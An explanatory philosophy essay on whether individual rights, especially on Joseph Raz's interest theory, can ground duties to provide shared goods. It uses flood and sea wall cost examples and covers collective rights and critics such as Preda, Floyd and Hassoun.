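# Can individual rights ground duties to provide shared goods such as AI safety research?

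## What does it mean for a right to ground a duty to provide a shared good?

A shared good benefits many people together. Examples include flood defences, clean air, street lighting and published research on AI safety, whose results anyone can use. Few people doubt that somebody ought to provide at least some of these goods, but they disagree about why. On one view, the duty comes from the rights of individuals, so a city must build a flood wall because each resident has a right to protection. On a rival view, no single resident has such a right, and the city's duty rests on the residents' combined interests, on fairness, or on the value of the good itself.

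The dispute is about what grounds the duty, meaning what justifies it rather than what accompanies it or follows from it.

### Accompanying a duty and justifying it

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, developed the standard account of how rights and duties go together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), an employee has a claim to her wages if and only if the employer has a duty to her to pay them. The two statements are equivalent, so neither can explain the other. The contract, rather than the employee's claim, explains why the employer must pay.

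If one right justifies another, the second does not also justify the first. In *The Nature of Rights*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1988) imagines owning every house in a street. If he bought the houses one at a time, he owns the street because he owns the houses. If he inherited the whole street from his grandfather, he owns each house because he owns the street. In both cases, his owning the street entails his owning each house, so we cannot tell from the entailment which right justifies the other.

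He makes a similar point about schooling. If children have a right to education, there is a duty to provide it, but the duty could exist without the right, for instance if its only basis were the economy's need for skilled workers. Asserting the right also means saying that the duty rests on the children's own interests. Similarly, a statute could give every resident a legal claim to a flood wall and impose a corresponding duty to provide it. We still wouldn't know whether the resident's interest in staying dry justified the duty, or whether the legislature gave her the claim only because she was a convenient person to enforce it.

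### The interest theory and the choice theory

Raz holds an interest theory of rights, which he defines on page 166 of *The Morality of Freedom*, the book that contains *The Nature of Rights*. In his definition, someone has a right exactly when they are capable of having rights and some part of their well-being (an interest) is, unless other considerations defeat it, "a sufficient reason" for placing somebody else under a duty. Beings whose well-being has ultimate value can have rights, and so can artificial persons such as corporations.

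The word "sufficient" matters most here, because an interest can be a reason for doing something without being enough to make it a duty. As Raz observed in *Right-Based Moralities* (1984), most people agree that one ought to give others information that is in their interest to have, but they do not generally think that the others have a right to it. Raz also requires that the conduct make a significant difference to the interest. This condition is hard to meet when thousands of people pay for a good together, because a single contribution may make hardly any difference to any one beneficiary.

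Defenders of the choice theory, also known as the will theory, hold instead that a right is control over another person's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". Someone who has received a promise has a right because she can release the promisor or hold him to his word, whether or not she gains by it. Critics reply that people have rights they cannot waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and that infants and comatose adults have rights although they cannot control anyone's duties. Bowen (2020), in *Beyond Normative Control*, examines a range of replies to these objections and concludes that none both keeps control as the ground of rights and correctly identifies which rights there are.

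Shared goods fit the choice theory badly for another reason. A resident could release the city from its duty to her, but unless her neighbours did the same, the city would still have to build the same wall, and she would still get it. Her control over the duty would not change what the city does. A choice theorist might therefore assign the right to an organised body that can decide for everyone. Adina Preda, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* counts as a choice theorist, holds that the only groups that can have rights are those with collective decision procedures.

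Interest theorists can easily explain infants' rights and unwaivable rights, but other cases are harder for them. A man may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on his wife's ticket and still have no right that it pay her. A judge has the right to pass a life sentence, though no interest of the judge's could justify so much power over a convict. Matthew Kramer, another interest theorist, holds that a right must do something that is typically in the interests of a holder of that kind, but that the holder's interest need not justify the right. On Kramer's version, a resident might well have a right to a flood wall, but that would not settle what grounds the city's duty. On Raz's version, a right is by definition the ground of a duty, so the argument about shared goods has to address his version.

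Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, doubts that Raz can claim that rights ground duties. She argues that, on his account, one starts with an interest and weighs it against all opposing considerations, including the burden on whoever would have the duty. If the interest prevails, somebody has a duty, and the right exists only once there is a duty. So the interest grounds the duty, and it is unclear what the right contributes. Raz's chapter contains a possible reply. He writes that rights are typically intermediate conclusions between ultimate values and duties, and that people who disagree about the values can still agree on the right and reason from there.

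For shared goods it makes little difference which of them is right in this exchange, since we can ask directly whether a resident's interest is enough to bind the city. It matters a good deal more whether the burden of a duty is weighed in deciding if the right exists or only afterwards. Preda gives the example of a drowning child and a lone bystander for whom rescue would be too burdensome. On Raz's account the bystander has no duty, so the child has no right against him. Preda thinks it more natural to say that the child keeps the right and the bystander justifiably infringes it. If Raz is correct, nobody can first establish a right to a flood wall and then use it to dismiss the expense, because the expense was already considered in deciding whether the right exists.

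### How old rights create new duties

Raz calls a right derivative when another right justifies it, and otherwise calls it a core right. His right to walk on his hands is derivative because it follows from his general right to personal liberty. That general right is based on his interest in being free to do as he wishes, so the right to walk on his hands does not depend on any interest in doing so. A broader right can also be derivative. If the rights to political, commercial and artistic speech each had a separate justification, the general right to free expression would be derivative, because it would only generalise from them.

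A right to flood defences would presumably be derivative too, because people care about them only as protection for their lives, health and houses. An argument for a duty to build them would have to start from a right to one of those things and add further premises, because a right to something often does not require others to secure it fully. In Raz's example, the right to personal security supports duties not to assault or imprison anyone, but it does not require others to protect a person from all accident or injury.

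A single right can ground several duties. The right to education, for example, may require individuals not to keep girls out of school and public authorities to provide schools. Raz argues that one can know that every child has this right without knowing whether the primary responsibility lies with parents or with the community, or whether that community is the town or the nation. Further principles of responsibility have to settle those questions.

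The list of duties is also open-ended, since a change of circumstances can create a new duty from an old right. Raz's example (p. 171) is the right to political participation. He thinks that in modern states with enormous bureaucracies, this right justifies a duty on the government to publish its plans before it decides on them and its reasons afterwards, with exceptions for matters such as defence secrets. He calls this a moral duty. English law did not impose it when he wrote, but he thought the legal right to participate gave Parliament or the courts a ground for imposing it.

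This dynamic feature, as Raz calls it, makes the appeal to rights attractive when a danger is new, because an existing right to life or security may be enough to ground a new duty once the facts have changed. But a new duty has to pass the same test as an old one, and in the publication case it is unclear whose interest passes it. Published plans are available to everybody, so the duty to publish them is already a duty to provide a shared good. Raz does not say in that passage whether one citizen's interest in participating would justify so large an undertaking. In *Right-Based Moralities* he discusses a similar case, the British public's right to know how the country was led into the Falklands War, as a possible example of a right that the public holds collectively but no member holds individually.

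### What kind of duty is at stake

A duty to build a wall or pay for research is positive, because it requires doing or supplying something. A duty not to breach the wall is negative, because one complies by refraining. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that this difference matters for rights. Without institutions, everyone still has a duty to respect a right against assault, but a right to health care doesn't specify who must provide it. Preda raises a related worry about cost and concludes that interests are likelier to justify universal human rights to non-interference than human rights to goods and services. Her conclusion depends on the rights being universal, which a right that residents hold against their own city need not be.

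The contrast is also less sharp in practice than in theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a legal system that enforces the right against assault may cost more than a welfare system.

Duties also differ in whether they are owed to anyone. A directed duty is owed to someone in particular. Whoever breaks it acts wrongly and also wrongs that person, who can normally expect an apology and compensation. The duty of the affluent to give to charity is usually thought to be undirected, because no specific person can complain of not having received the money. In a purer case, Raz argues that the owner of a Van Gogh has a duty not to destroy it but owes that duty to no one. The duty arises from the respect that everybody should have for art as one of the things that give life meaning. Readers who think the owner merely ought to keep the painting will reject the example, and Raz concedes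 that it will persuade few who are not already half willing to accept it. Still, it shows what a duty without a right would look like. If the duty to provide a shared good were undirected, a city that failed to provide the good would deserve criticism but would not have wronged any resident.

### Public goods and free-riding

Many shared goods are public goods in the economist's sense. A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily keep others from using it. Both properties come in degrees. A park, for example, is non-rival until it gets crowded. In the town Raz describes, the water supply is a public good only because nobody can cut off a single household with the existing pipes.

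These properties weaken the incentive to pay. Suppose that 1,000 households live behind a flood wall, and that every £100 spent on it gives each household extra protection worth £1. A household that contributes £100 creates £1,000 worth of protection but receives only £1 of it, so it loses £99 whatever the others do. If every household reasons this way, there is no wall. If they all paid, each would receive £1,000 worth of protection for £100, a gain of £900. The same problem arises among *n* people whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *c* is the cost of each contribution and *b* is the benefit it gives each person. A household does best if it keeps its £100 while the other 999 pay. Taking the benefit without contributing to the cost is called free-riding.

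Andrei Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, distinguishes this problem from simple coordination, where people will do their part once they know the common plan. He notes that some form of sanction is necessary when people have a strong incentive to defect. The arithmetic gives the households a good reason to want an enforceable scheme, but it does not show that anyone has a right to the wall, or that a household which never agreed to the scheme owes £100.

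Marmor and Raz use the phrase "collective good" differently. Marmor uses it for any good that takes collective action to produce, such as national security. Raz in 1984 uses it for a public good whose benefits nobody could parcel out even with better technology, such as the tolerance of a tolerant society. The abstract of his later book chapter, *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), refers instead to "public goods that are intrinsically valuable". Clean air in a polluted city is therefore a collective good for Marmor but not for Raz, who regards it as only contingently public and as valuable mainly for the sake of health. Marmor sees no theoretical difficulty in a right to collective goods, while Raz thinks individuals are unlikely to have one, but they are mostly talking about different things. It is safest to reserve the phrase for goods that are public and valuable in themselves, and to attribute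 it to Raz each time. His argument that personal autonomy depends on collective goods requires that sense. Participatory goods, such as a convivial party, are a third kind, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Marmor calls these "common goods".

### Three possible answers

One answer is that an individual right grounds the duty. Each resident's interest in not drowning is then enough by itself to require the city to build the wall, and the city owes it to each of them separately. Marmor takes this view of clean air. He holds that people's interest in it is important enough to justify duties on others, and that the need for collective action affects only the cost and the choice of who must act. He offers little argument for this. The legal theorist Denise Réaume has a similar example, in which an industrialist who fouls a town's air violates the right of each inhabitant.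 But the industrialist's duty is to stop polluting, and a duty to supply something would need further argument.

The residents might instead hold the right jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights describes a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways would not oblige the authorities to build a network of them, but the combined interests of all the pedestrians might. The right would then belong to the pedestrians as a group, and none of them could claim the walkways based on her own interest alone.

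Alternatively, no right may ground the duty. The city might have a duty to build the wall because fairness requires those who share a benefit to share its cost, because the wall is worth having, or because providing such goods is part of what governments are for. Residents might still acquire legal claims to the wall, but those claims would come after the duty and would not explain it.

Only one of these answers can be true of a given duty, since one resident's interest is not enough under the second and no right grounds the duty under the third. But fairness and a right can both support the same duty. So a sound fairness argument for the flood wall would not establish the third answer, because a resident, or all the residents together, might also have a right to the wall.

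## Why did Joseph Raz think autonomy requires shared goods that no one has a right to?

Raz made his main argument on this question in *Right-Based Moralities*, a 1984 essay that became chapter 8 of *The Morality of Freedom* in 1986. He argued that people can live autonomous lives only in a society that has certain shared goods, but that no individual has a right to those goods. If both claims are true, a duty to maintain these goods must be grounded in something other than an individual's right.

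### The claim that morality rests on rights

Raz was arguing against two philosophers who had put rights at the foundation of morality. Ronald Dworkin had suggested that any political theory treats either goals, rights or duties as fundamental and derives the others from them, and he thought the correct theory started from rights. J. L. Mackie applied the same classification to morality as a whole and claimed that morality was right-based, or at least that people should invent one that was. Raz defines a right-based morality as one whose basic principles give certain individuals certain rights, with every other valid moral view following from those principles and non-moral facts. Under such a morality, a city would have a duty to build a flood wall only if somebody's right required it.

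Raz first objects that a right-based theory leaves out a good deal of morality. Rights ground only duties, but people also have moral reasons that are not duties. In Raz's example, he ought to let a neighbour who has locked himself out use his phone, though he has no duty to. He does have a duty to saw off an overhanging branch this week, because he promised to. Yet he probably has more reason to lend the phone than to cut the branch this week instead of next week. Raz concludes that a duty is a special kind of requirement and not just a very strong reason. A right-based theory can include some ordinary reasons, since anyone with a duty has reason to take steps towards performing it. But Raz thinks this makes ordinary reasons look far less important than they are, and he objects similarly about virtue.

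Raz admitted that these complaints did not yet show any real moral loss, so he turned to autonomy, which Mackie also valued, to show one. Mackie's fundamental right was roughly the right of people "progressively to choose how they shall live", and Raz took him to believe that only a right-based morality could express the value of autonomy. Raz replied that anyone who values autonomy for its own sake has reason to reject right-based morality.

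### From autonomy to shared goods

The argument concerns inherently public goods, the kind that no technology could parcel out, such as the tolerance of a tolerant society. It can be set out in nine steps:

1. Whatever is good or bad is so ultimately because of what it contributes, or could contribute, to human life and its quality.
2. An autonomous life is good in itself.
3. A life is autonomous only if the person has an adequate range of acceptable options and shapes the life by choosing among them.
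4. Many of these options consist partly in social practices and institutions.
5. Some of those practices and institutions are inherently public goods.
6. Whatever is part of something good in itself, and adds to its value, is intrinsically valuable too.
7. So some inherently public goods are intrinsically valuable (from 2 to 6).
8. One person's interest in having these goods is not enough to place others under a duty to provide them.
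9. So individuals have no right to these goods, and morality includes fundamental values that are not rights (from 7 and 8).

Raz calls the first premise the humanistic principle. None of the later steps follows from it, but he states it because humanists often assume that inherently public goods have only instrumental value. On their view, a tolerant society is good because it spares people petty persecution and lets them develop their tastes freely, and claiming any further value for it would mean valuing something other than human life. Raz calls the combination of humanism and this assumption about public goods "moral individualism", and argues that a humanist can reject it.

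Raz uses art as an example. Suppose a life that includes looking at paintings is good in itself, and the quality of that life explains why. The paintings are then part of what makes the life good, because nobody can experience a painting that does not exist. Raz calls them constituent goods and counts such goods as intrinsically valuable. A classical utilitarian would say instead that paintings are only a means to pleasant sensations, which something else might have caused equally well. Both views are humanist, since both explain the value of art by its place in human lives, but on Raz's view a pill that caused the same sensations could not replace the paintings.

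Autonomy has a similar structure. In 1984 Raz described an autonomous person as the author of his own life. *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016, p. 204) notes that the 1986 version has only "part author". Whether a person is autonomous depends on both what he could have done and what he did, so someone who just drifts through life is not autonomous, even if he has plenty of opportunities. A defender of right-based morality would have to say that an autonomous life is just one in which nobody violates the person's rights. Raz thinks there are serious objections to this, since it makes what people do with their opportunities irrelevant to how autonomous they are, but he does not rely on them.

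The options must also be acceptable. Raz imagines a castaway on an island full of deadly insects, with hardly any food, who spends his whole life barely surviving. He makes choices constantly, but his life is not autonomous. Burra reports that Raz's 1986 book adds two more characters: a man in a pit who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman who can think only about staying alive. An adequate range of options must include both major and minor choices, with enough variety for people to move about, use their imaginations and occupy their minds.

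The fourth premise, that options consist partly in social practices, is the most distinctive part of the argument. Raz's best example is marriage. Two people can live together anywhere, but they can marry only where their society has an institution of marriage that is open to them. He observed in 1984 that in many countries a gay couple could cohabit but could not marry. They could imitate other relationships, but they had to work out their own as they went along, without an established framework. Similarly, a hermit could design buildings every day without being an architect, because being an architect means belonging to a profession that a society recognises. The profession is part of what makes up the option of becoming an architect, not just a cause of it.

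It is less clear that these institutions are inherently public. Raz says that nobody except the potential beneficiary controls how the benefits of having a legal profession or gay marriage are distributed. But a society can have a legal profession and bar women from it, and the gay couples in his own example could not marry even though their societies had marriage. He could answer that they lacked a different good, a form of marriage open to gay couples, and that once a society has that good, nobody hands out its benefits case by case. That answer works better for the general character of a society than for access to a particular profession, which a licensing body may well control.

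Premise 8, that one person's interest is not sufficient to ground the duty, relies on Raz's definition of a right. Raz considers a beautiful, prosperous town in a tolerant, cultured society. Living there is in each inhabitant's interest, which is a reason to make the town like this. He thinks it does not give an inhabitant a right to such a town, because maintaining it constrains the lives of most of the population. Still, he is "inclined to say" that the government has a duty to pursue these things. This duty rests on everyone's interests and on the fact that governments are special institutions with limited functions and powers.

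### Duties that derive from nobody's right

If the government can have such a duty, some duties do not come from individual rights. Raz gives two further examples to show that this can be true even of intrinsic duties, his term for duties that do not exist simply to produce some benefit.

The view that an act can be wrong just because there is a duty not to do it faces an obvious objection. We can ask why there is a duty not to do this act rather than some other. Any answer seems bound to mention a right, a harm or some value at risk, and then the duty looks like a means of protecting that thing.

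Raz answers the objection by combining an instrumental reason with one based on the nature of friendship. He assumes that friends have a duty to compensate each other, at least partly, for harm they cause without fault. Compensation benefits the friend, which explains why the duty is to compensate rather than to make some other gesture. But the benefit cannot be the whole justification, because then everyone would owe compensation to everyone they accidentally harmed. Friendship consists partly in friends showing their special concern for each other, and by convention, offering compensation unasked is a particularly clear way to show it. The duty is therefore part of friendship, so it is intrinsically worth having if friendship is.

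The same combination explains the case of the Van Gogh. The owner has instrumental reasons not to destroy the painting: he could sell it, and many people would enjoy seeing it. Raz does not think these reasons alone amount to a duty, and he grants that ownership gives the man a right to destroy the painting, in the sense that nobody else has a right that he refrain. The reasons become a duty because everyone owes art respect, which consists partly in acting in ways that express it. Destroying a great painting is such a flagrant failure of respect that even an owner who finds art boring has a duty not to do it.

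A defender of rights could make the weaker claim that rights are the basis only of morality in a narrow sense, meaning the principles that limit people's pursuit of their own goals for the sake of others. Raz replies that the owner's duty is such a limit, but other people's interests do not fully explain it. He also doubts that the division between this narrow morality and people's own goals can be fundamental, because knowing what others have a right to requires knowing what makes a life worthwhile, and that knowledge also shapes one's own goals.

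These examples support the claim that duties can exist without rights more strongly than the claim that there is a duty to supply shared goods. The owner of the Van Gogh can fulfil the duty by not destroying the painting. A duty to pay for a museum would demand much more, and it is harder to believe that refusing to pay shows the same contempt for art as burning a picture. Raz needs the argument from autonomy to support positive duties like this one.

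### The autonomy-based duties

Raz develops three duties in chapters 14 and 15 of *The Morality of Freedom* (pp. 407–408). Floyd, in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, describes them as duties to be tolerant, to help people develop the inner capacities needed for an autonomous life, and to provide everyone with an adequate range of options. The inner capacities include rational competence and the ability to plan. Raz stresses that these duties go far beyond non-interference. He also says that governments in particular must provide options by creating an environment where individuals have an adequate range and the opportunity to choose from it (p. 418).

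Raz limits when a state may force people to contribute to shared goods. According to the abstract of *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), chapter 15 of the book, he accepts the harm principle, so the law may use coercion only to prevent harm. He wants the state to promote good ways of life by maintaining the conditions for them, without coercing anyone into them. But maintaining those conditions costs money, and Floyd quotes a later essay in which Raz treats taxation as coercive and justified only so far as it helps promote and protect everyone's autonomy. These positions are consistent only if withholding one's share can count as harming the people whose options depend on it.

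Raz does not infer that each person has a right to autonomy. In 1984 he left the question open, saying only that the political effects of such a right would be very different from what people usually suppose. It could not be just a right against coercion, because nearly every major social decision affects somebody's autonomy. By 1986 he had decided that there is no right to personal autonomy. Burra cites pages 246–247 for this and notes that Raz therefore does not derive freedom of conscience or expression from such a right. Raz still thinks autonomy explains why those freedoms matter. The 1984 essay already contains a reason for the denial, since Raz argues there that a person's interest in autonomy is not enough by itself to bind others to ensure that society offers all the necessary options.

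Hassoun (2014), in *Raz on the Right to Autonomy*, argues that Raz's denial of a right to autonomy puts him in a dilemma. Unless he limits his account of rights, his argument against a right to autonomy also works against almost every other supposed right. But if he limits it in the traditional way, his account supports a right to autonomy. The right to a fair trial illustrates the first problem. A fair trial requires courts, which need contributions from many people who will never meet the defendant. If needing so many contributors rules out a right to autonomy, Raz has to explain why it does not also rule out a right to a fair trial. Hassoun leaves open whether Raz could limit his account in another way that avoids both results.

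Others have attacked the duty to provide options itself. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that the conditions for an adequate range of options are much more demanding than people commonly suppose, and that there is no plausible case for providing such a range to every member of society. He also disputes Raz's view that immoral options contribute nothing of value, arguing that some people may need access to bad options for their range to be adequate. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a later chapter on the same part of Raz's book, likewise finds it too strong to claim that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options do not matter to its value. If bad options can also matter to autonomy, society would have to maintain a wider range than Raz allowed, and it would be harder to justify spending public money on it.

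### Is part of a good life good in itself?

Raz reasons that a practice is intrinsically valuable if it is part of an autonomous life. The inference is sound on his definitions, but it does not extend to everything an autonomous life depends on. Such a life requires oxygen, for example, but oxygen is not part of it in the relevant sense. Similarly, a flood wall may keep an architect alive, but being an architect does not consist even partly in living behind a wall, so the wall is only a means.

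Individual practices also seem replaceable. Raz defines a constituent good as one without which the whole would be less valuable. Yet autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, and someone with hundreds of good careers to choose from would hardly be less autonomous if architecture had never become a profession. Raz's most cautious conclusion, that living in a society is intrinsically good "at the very least", reflects this. He extends the claim to many particular practices by adding views about human beings as social animals and about which options are worthwhile.

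Whether a practice is intrinsically valuable has no bearing on whether anyone has a right to it. Raz denies that anyone has such a right because he thinks one person's interest is too slight to justify duties that affect so many people. The same reason would apply to an expensive good that was valuable only as a means, such as an army. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about the value of social practices and still claim a right to them, by arguing that a person's interest in autonomy is weighty enough to justify those duties.

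### Which rights does the argument exclude?

Raz concludes that morality is not right-based. To establish this, he needs only one fundamental value or duty that does not derive from rights, so individuals could still have rights to many shared goods. He thinks it "unlikely" that an argument for an individual right to a collective good, in his sense, would succeed, and he especially doubts that such a right could be fundamental. These claims do not rule out a derivative right to a flood wall based on the right to life, because a flood wall is not a collective good in his sense and the right to it would not be fundamental.

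Raz also mentions an opponent who agrees that autonomy requires collective goods but argues that, since people have a fundamental right to autonomy, they have a right to those goods too. Raz's only reply is that one person's interest is not enough to ground a duty to provide them. He concedes at the outset that his arguments "do not amount to proof" and that they presuppose moral views he does not defend.

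### Whose interests are the ground?

On the humanistic principle, social practices are valuable only because of their place in people's lives, so perhaps individual interests provide all the justification. According to Kolliniati's *Human rights and collective goods* (2019), T. M. Scanlon reads Raz in roughly this way, taking rights that protect collective goods to rest on individuals' interests in having those goods. Kolliniati rejects this reading. She argues that collective goods are at the core of Raz's account, that rights exist to preserve them, and that interests have only an instrumental role.

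Scanlon's reading fits the 1984 text better. Raz defines a right by its holder's interest and explains the intrinsic value of art by the quality of a life with art. Kolliniati is right that Raz rejects individualism, but the individualism he rejects is the thesis that collective goods are valuable only as means. He can reject that thesis and still hold that the value of these goods lies in what they contribute to individual lives.

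The government's duty to maintain a tolerant society can rest entirely on the well-being of individuals without resting on any individual's right, because no one person's well-being is enough to justify the duty. The residents behind a flood wall could be in the same position. Their lives and homes would be the whole reason for building it, but no resident's interest would be enough on its own to give her a right to it.

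### May people refuse to support options they do not want?

Floyd raises a different difficulty. He argues that Raz's account of what people have reason to do allows those who would have to pay for shared goods to refuse. Raz believes that many pairs of values are incommensurable, meaning that neither value is better and the two are not equal. Reason rules out some actions, such as destroying valuable things, but it usually leaves several that a person may choose. People then follow their tastes and existing goals, and the more they have invested in a goal, the stronger the reasons it gives them. Commitment to one way of life also often involves thinking that rival ways are inferior.

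Suppose someone loves opera and has no interest in a minority art form that needs public money to survive. Raz cannot call her irrational for preferring to fund opera. Floyd also imagines a Muslim doctor, in a mostly Muslim country, who wants the government to pay for hospitals and mosques. Most of her fellow citizens share her goals, but a Christian minority does not. It seems reasonable for the majority to spend public money on what they care about, and they probably will. Floyd concludes that people who are reasonable by Raz's standards will probably fail to do what his political morality requires.

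Floyd considers three replies from Raz's own writings. The first is that personal goals and morality tend to coincide, because good teachers, drivers and friends serve their communities by pursuing their own goals. Floyd answers that caring about some people does not entail supporting everyone's options. The second is that people have a special value of their own because they can value things. Floyd grants that this may give others strong reasons to help them, but he thinks community centres, general education and a prosperous economy could satisfy those reasons. The third is that respect, which Raz thinks can bind people whatever their goals, gives them a reason to support others' options. Drawing on the legal philosopher Leslie Green, Floyd answers that respect requires people not to destroy what others value, but he regards promoting it as optional.

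People can have a duty even if they are likely to neglect it, so the objection threatens Raz only where it claims that they may permissibly neglect it. His remarks about the neighbour's phone and the branch suggest an answer to that claim. If a duty is a special kind of requirement, it limits which options are open before taste comes into play. The opera lover may spend her evenings as she likes, but if she has a duty to contribute to other people's options, her love of opera does not release her from it. Floyd can still ask why contributing is a duty, and the incommensurability of opera and other arts does not settle that question.

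Floyd's proposal about community centres also helps Raz more than Floyd acknowledges. The duty requires only that everyone have an adequate range of options, so such measures fulfil it if they provide that range. Floyd relies on other passages, in which Raz calls for disproportionate support for smaller groups and warns of severe redistribution. The objection is much stronger against those demands than against the duty.

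Raz's best reply is probably that governments, not individuals, have the duty to provide options. Floyd mentions this in a footnote, crediting a reviewer, and says that it would significantly change Raz's project. The change looks smaller given that Raz's 1984 essay already assigns governments the duty to maintain a tolerant and cultured society. Individuals have latitude to favour their own goals, but a government has no personal goals to favour. Citizens would then need only to pay their taxes and let the government do its job. But in a democracy they also choose the government, so unless voters have some duty not to block the funding, the government could have a duty that its citizens were free to prevent it from performing.

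## Can one person's interest justify a duty whose cost falls on many?

Raz's argument from autonomy depends on the premise that one person's interest in a shared good is too slight to impose a duty on everyone who would have to provide it. He mostly treats this premise as common opinion and does not explain how to weigh one person's interest against a burden shared by thousands. A numerical example shows how much the answer depends on how one weighs the two.

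### One resident against £5 million

Suppose a sea wall costs £5 million and protects 10,000 residents, each of whom gains £800 from it. Together they gain £8 million, and if they split the cost equally, each pays £500. The sums represent the strength of people's interests and burdens, which Raz does not measure in money.

One resident's £800 cannot justify a cost of £5 million, which is 6,250 times as large. But her £800 is more than the £500 each neighbour would pay. Someone who believes in an individual right to the wall might conclude that her interest outweighs each neighbour's burden, so each owes it to her to contribute his £500.

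That conclusion rests on comparing the benefit of 10,000 payments with the cost of one. If her benefit rises in proportion to the money spent, a neighbour's £500 pays for a ten-thousandth of the wall and brings her only 8p of benefit. His cost is again 6,250 times her gain, because splitting the bill among 10,000 payers divides both the cost and the benefit of each payment by 10,000.

So her interest does not justify a duty on each neighbour separately, because one neighbour's payment does not make the significant difference to her interest that Raz requires. All the payments together do make that difference, bringing her £800, but they cost the neighbours £5 million, so her interest does not justify a duty on all of them together either. The residents' combined interests outweigh the cost in both cases. The whole wall is worth £8 million to them and costs £5 million, and each neighbour's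 £500 brings them £800 in total.

An opponent could object that comparing £800 with £5 million is lopsided, since it adds up the burdens of all the payers but counts the benefit to only one person. Raz could reply that asking whether her interest is enough by itself requires this comparison. Suppose the other 9,999 residents put their houses on stilts and no longer need the wall. If her interest had been sufficient all along, she could still demand that the city spend £5 million on a wall worth £800 to her. It is hard to believe she could, so her claim must have depended on her neighbours' interests too.

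Raz's reasoning about Oxford implies that a resident would not gain a right to the wall even if a donor offered to pay for all of it. Raz has a strong interest in Oxford keeping its historic character, and he supposes that this might conflict with nobody else's interests. He still denies that he has a right to it, because a duty exists only if it would defeat certain conflicting considerations if they arose. He does not specify which considerations these are, but the ordinary cost of supplying the good is presumably one of them.

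His premise is still weaker for sea walls than for the goods he discusses. One of his reasons for doubting individual rights to collective goods (in his sense) is that others may owe a person only respect for her integrity and the satisfaction of her basic needs. Protection from drowning is a basic need, unlike a tolerant and cultured society. The only obstacle to an individual right to a sea wall is therefore the wall's total cost compared with one person's interest. That interest could outweigh the cost if the wall were cheap enough or the danger grave enough.

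### If the wall is useless until it is finished

A sea wall with a gap in it may protect nobody. If the wall needs all 10,000 payments to do any good, the value of one payment depends on whether the other 9,999 are made.

| What people pay | Cost | Gain to one resident | Gain to all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pay | £5,000,000 | £800 | £8,000,000 |
| One payment, if benefits rise evenly | £500 | £0.08 | £800 |
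| One payment, if it completes the wall | £500 | £800 | £8,000,000 |
| One payment, if the wall remains incomplete | £500 | £0 | £0 |

If everyone else has paid, the last £500 completes the wall. One resident's interest then outweighs the last payer's cost, and she has a good case that he owes it to her to pay. He also gains £300 by paying, so he has no incentive to free-ride. The same holds for every payer who can rely on all the others. But if somebody else refuses and nobody makes up the difference, a further £500 achieves nothing, and even the combined interests of all the residents give no reason to pay it.

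In practice, payers rarely know which situation they are in. A payment with a chance *p* of completing the wall is worth, on average, £800 × *p* to one resident and £8 million × *p* to all of them. One resident's interest therefore outweighs the £500 cost only if *p* is above 62.5 per cent, while the residents' combined interests outweigh it if *p* is above 1 in 16,000.

One resident's interest can therefore justify each person's duty to pay only if each payment is necessary. Suppose the city bills 10,100 people because it expects some to default. If they all pay, no single payment is necessary, so no resident's interest can justify any particular person's duty. But it would be odd if a safety margin in the city's budget released everyone from a duty to pay. The payers' duties seem to come from the scheme as a whole rather than from the difference each payment makes.

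Making the wall all-or-nothing also doesn't make the duty on everyone together any easier to justify, because the wall still costs them £5 million and brings any one resident a benefit worth £800.

### Rights that residents hold jointly

Raz can give the residents a right without claiming that any one of them could justify the wall alone. On page 208 of *The Morality of Freedom*, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he sets three conditions for a collective right:

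1. The interests of human beings justify a duty on somebody.
2. What people have a right to is a public good, and the reason is that it benefits them in their capacity as group members.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough by itself to justify the duty.

Raz's main example is national self-determination. Yasser Arafat, who led the Palestine Liberation Organization when Raz wrote, had an interest in Palestinian self-determination. Arafat's interest and those of other Palestinians together justified a right to it, but his alone could not have, so the right belonged to the Palestinian people and not to him.

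The sea wall can meet these conditions too, provided that enough people live behind it. The wall costs £5 million and each resident gains £800, so their combined gains exceed the cost only if there are more than 6,250 of them. In 1984 Raz wrote that the size of a group affects the strength of its right but not whether the right exists. By 1986 he thought that size affects both. The sea wall supports this later view, since 5,000 residents would gain only £4 million from it. Peter Jones, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on group rights, makes a similar point about a linguistic minority that wants public services in its own language. He finds it implausible to ignore how many people speak the language, given the cost of the services.

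Even so, a surplus of benefits over costs is not enough to create a duty. A concert hall might be worth more to a town than it costs without the town owing it to anyone. Raz's first condition requires interests that justify a duty, but he gives no formula for when combined interests do so.

Jones also gives the example of a city whose pedestrians might together have a right to safe walkways, which is closer to the sea wall. He does not insist that they have this right, but uses the example to show that a collective right can be to something a person could also enjoy alone, since a lone pedestrian would also value a safe walkway. The example also leads him to question Raz's second condition, because the pedestrians have nothing relevant in common except their interest in walking safely. The residents behind a sea wall likewise need no common culture or organisation.

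Preda points out in *Group rights and shared interests* (2013), drawing on Jones, that members of a group who hold a right jointly cannot hold it against themselves. This is a problem when the same 10,000 people need the wall and must pay for it. They can hold the right against the city as a separate body with its own powers and duties, or against a national government, but not against themselves as a collection of individuals.

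Preda also doubts that shared interests can ground a joint right. In her view, sharing an interest can increase the total good at stake, but it does not make the interest a more important kind of interest, just as an orchestra whose members all play the same note produces only a louder note. She accepts that the larger total may justify a duty, but joint rights then face her general objection to Raz's theory, that the duty comes before the right.

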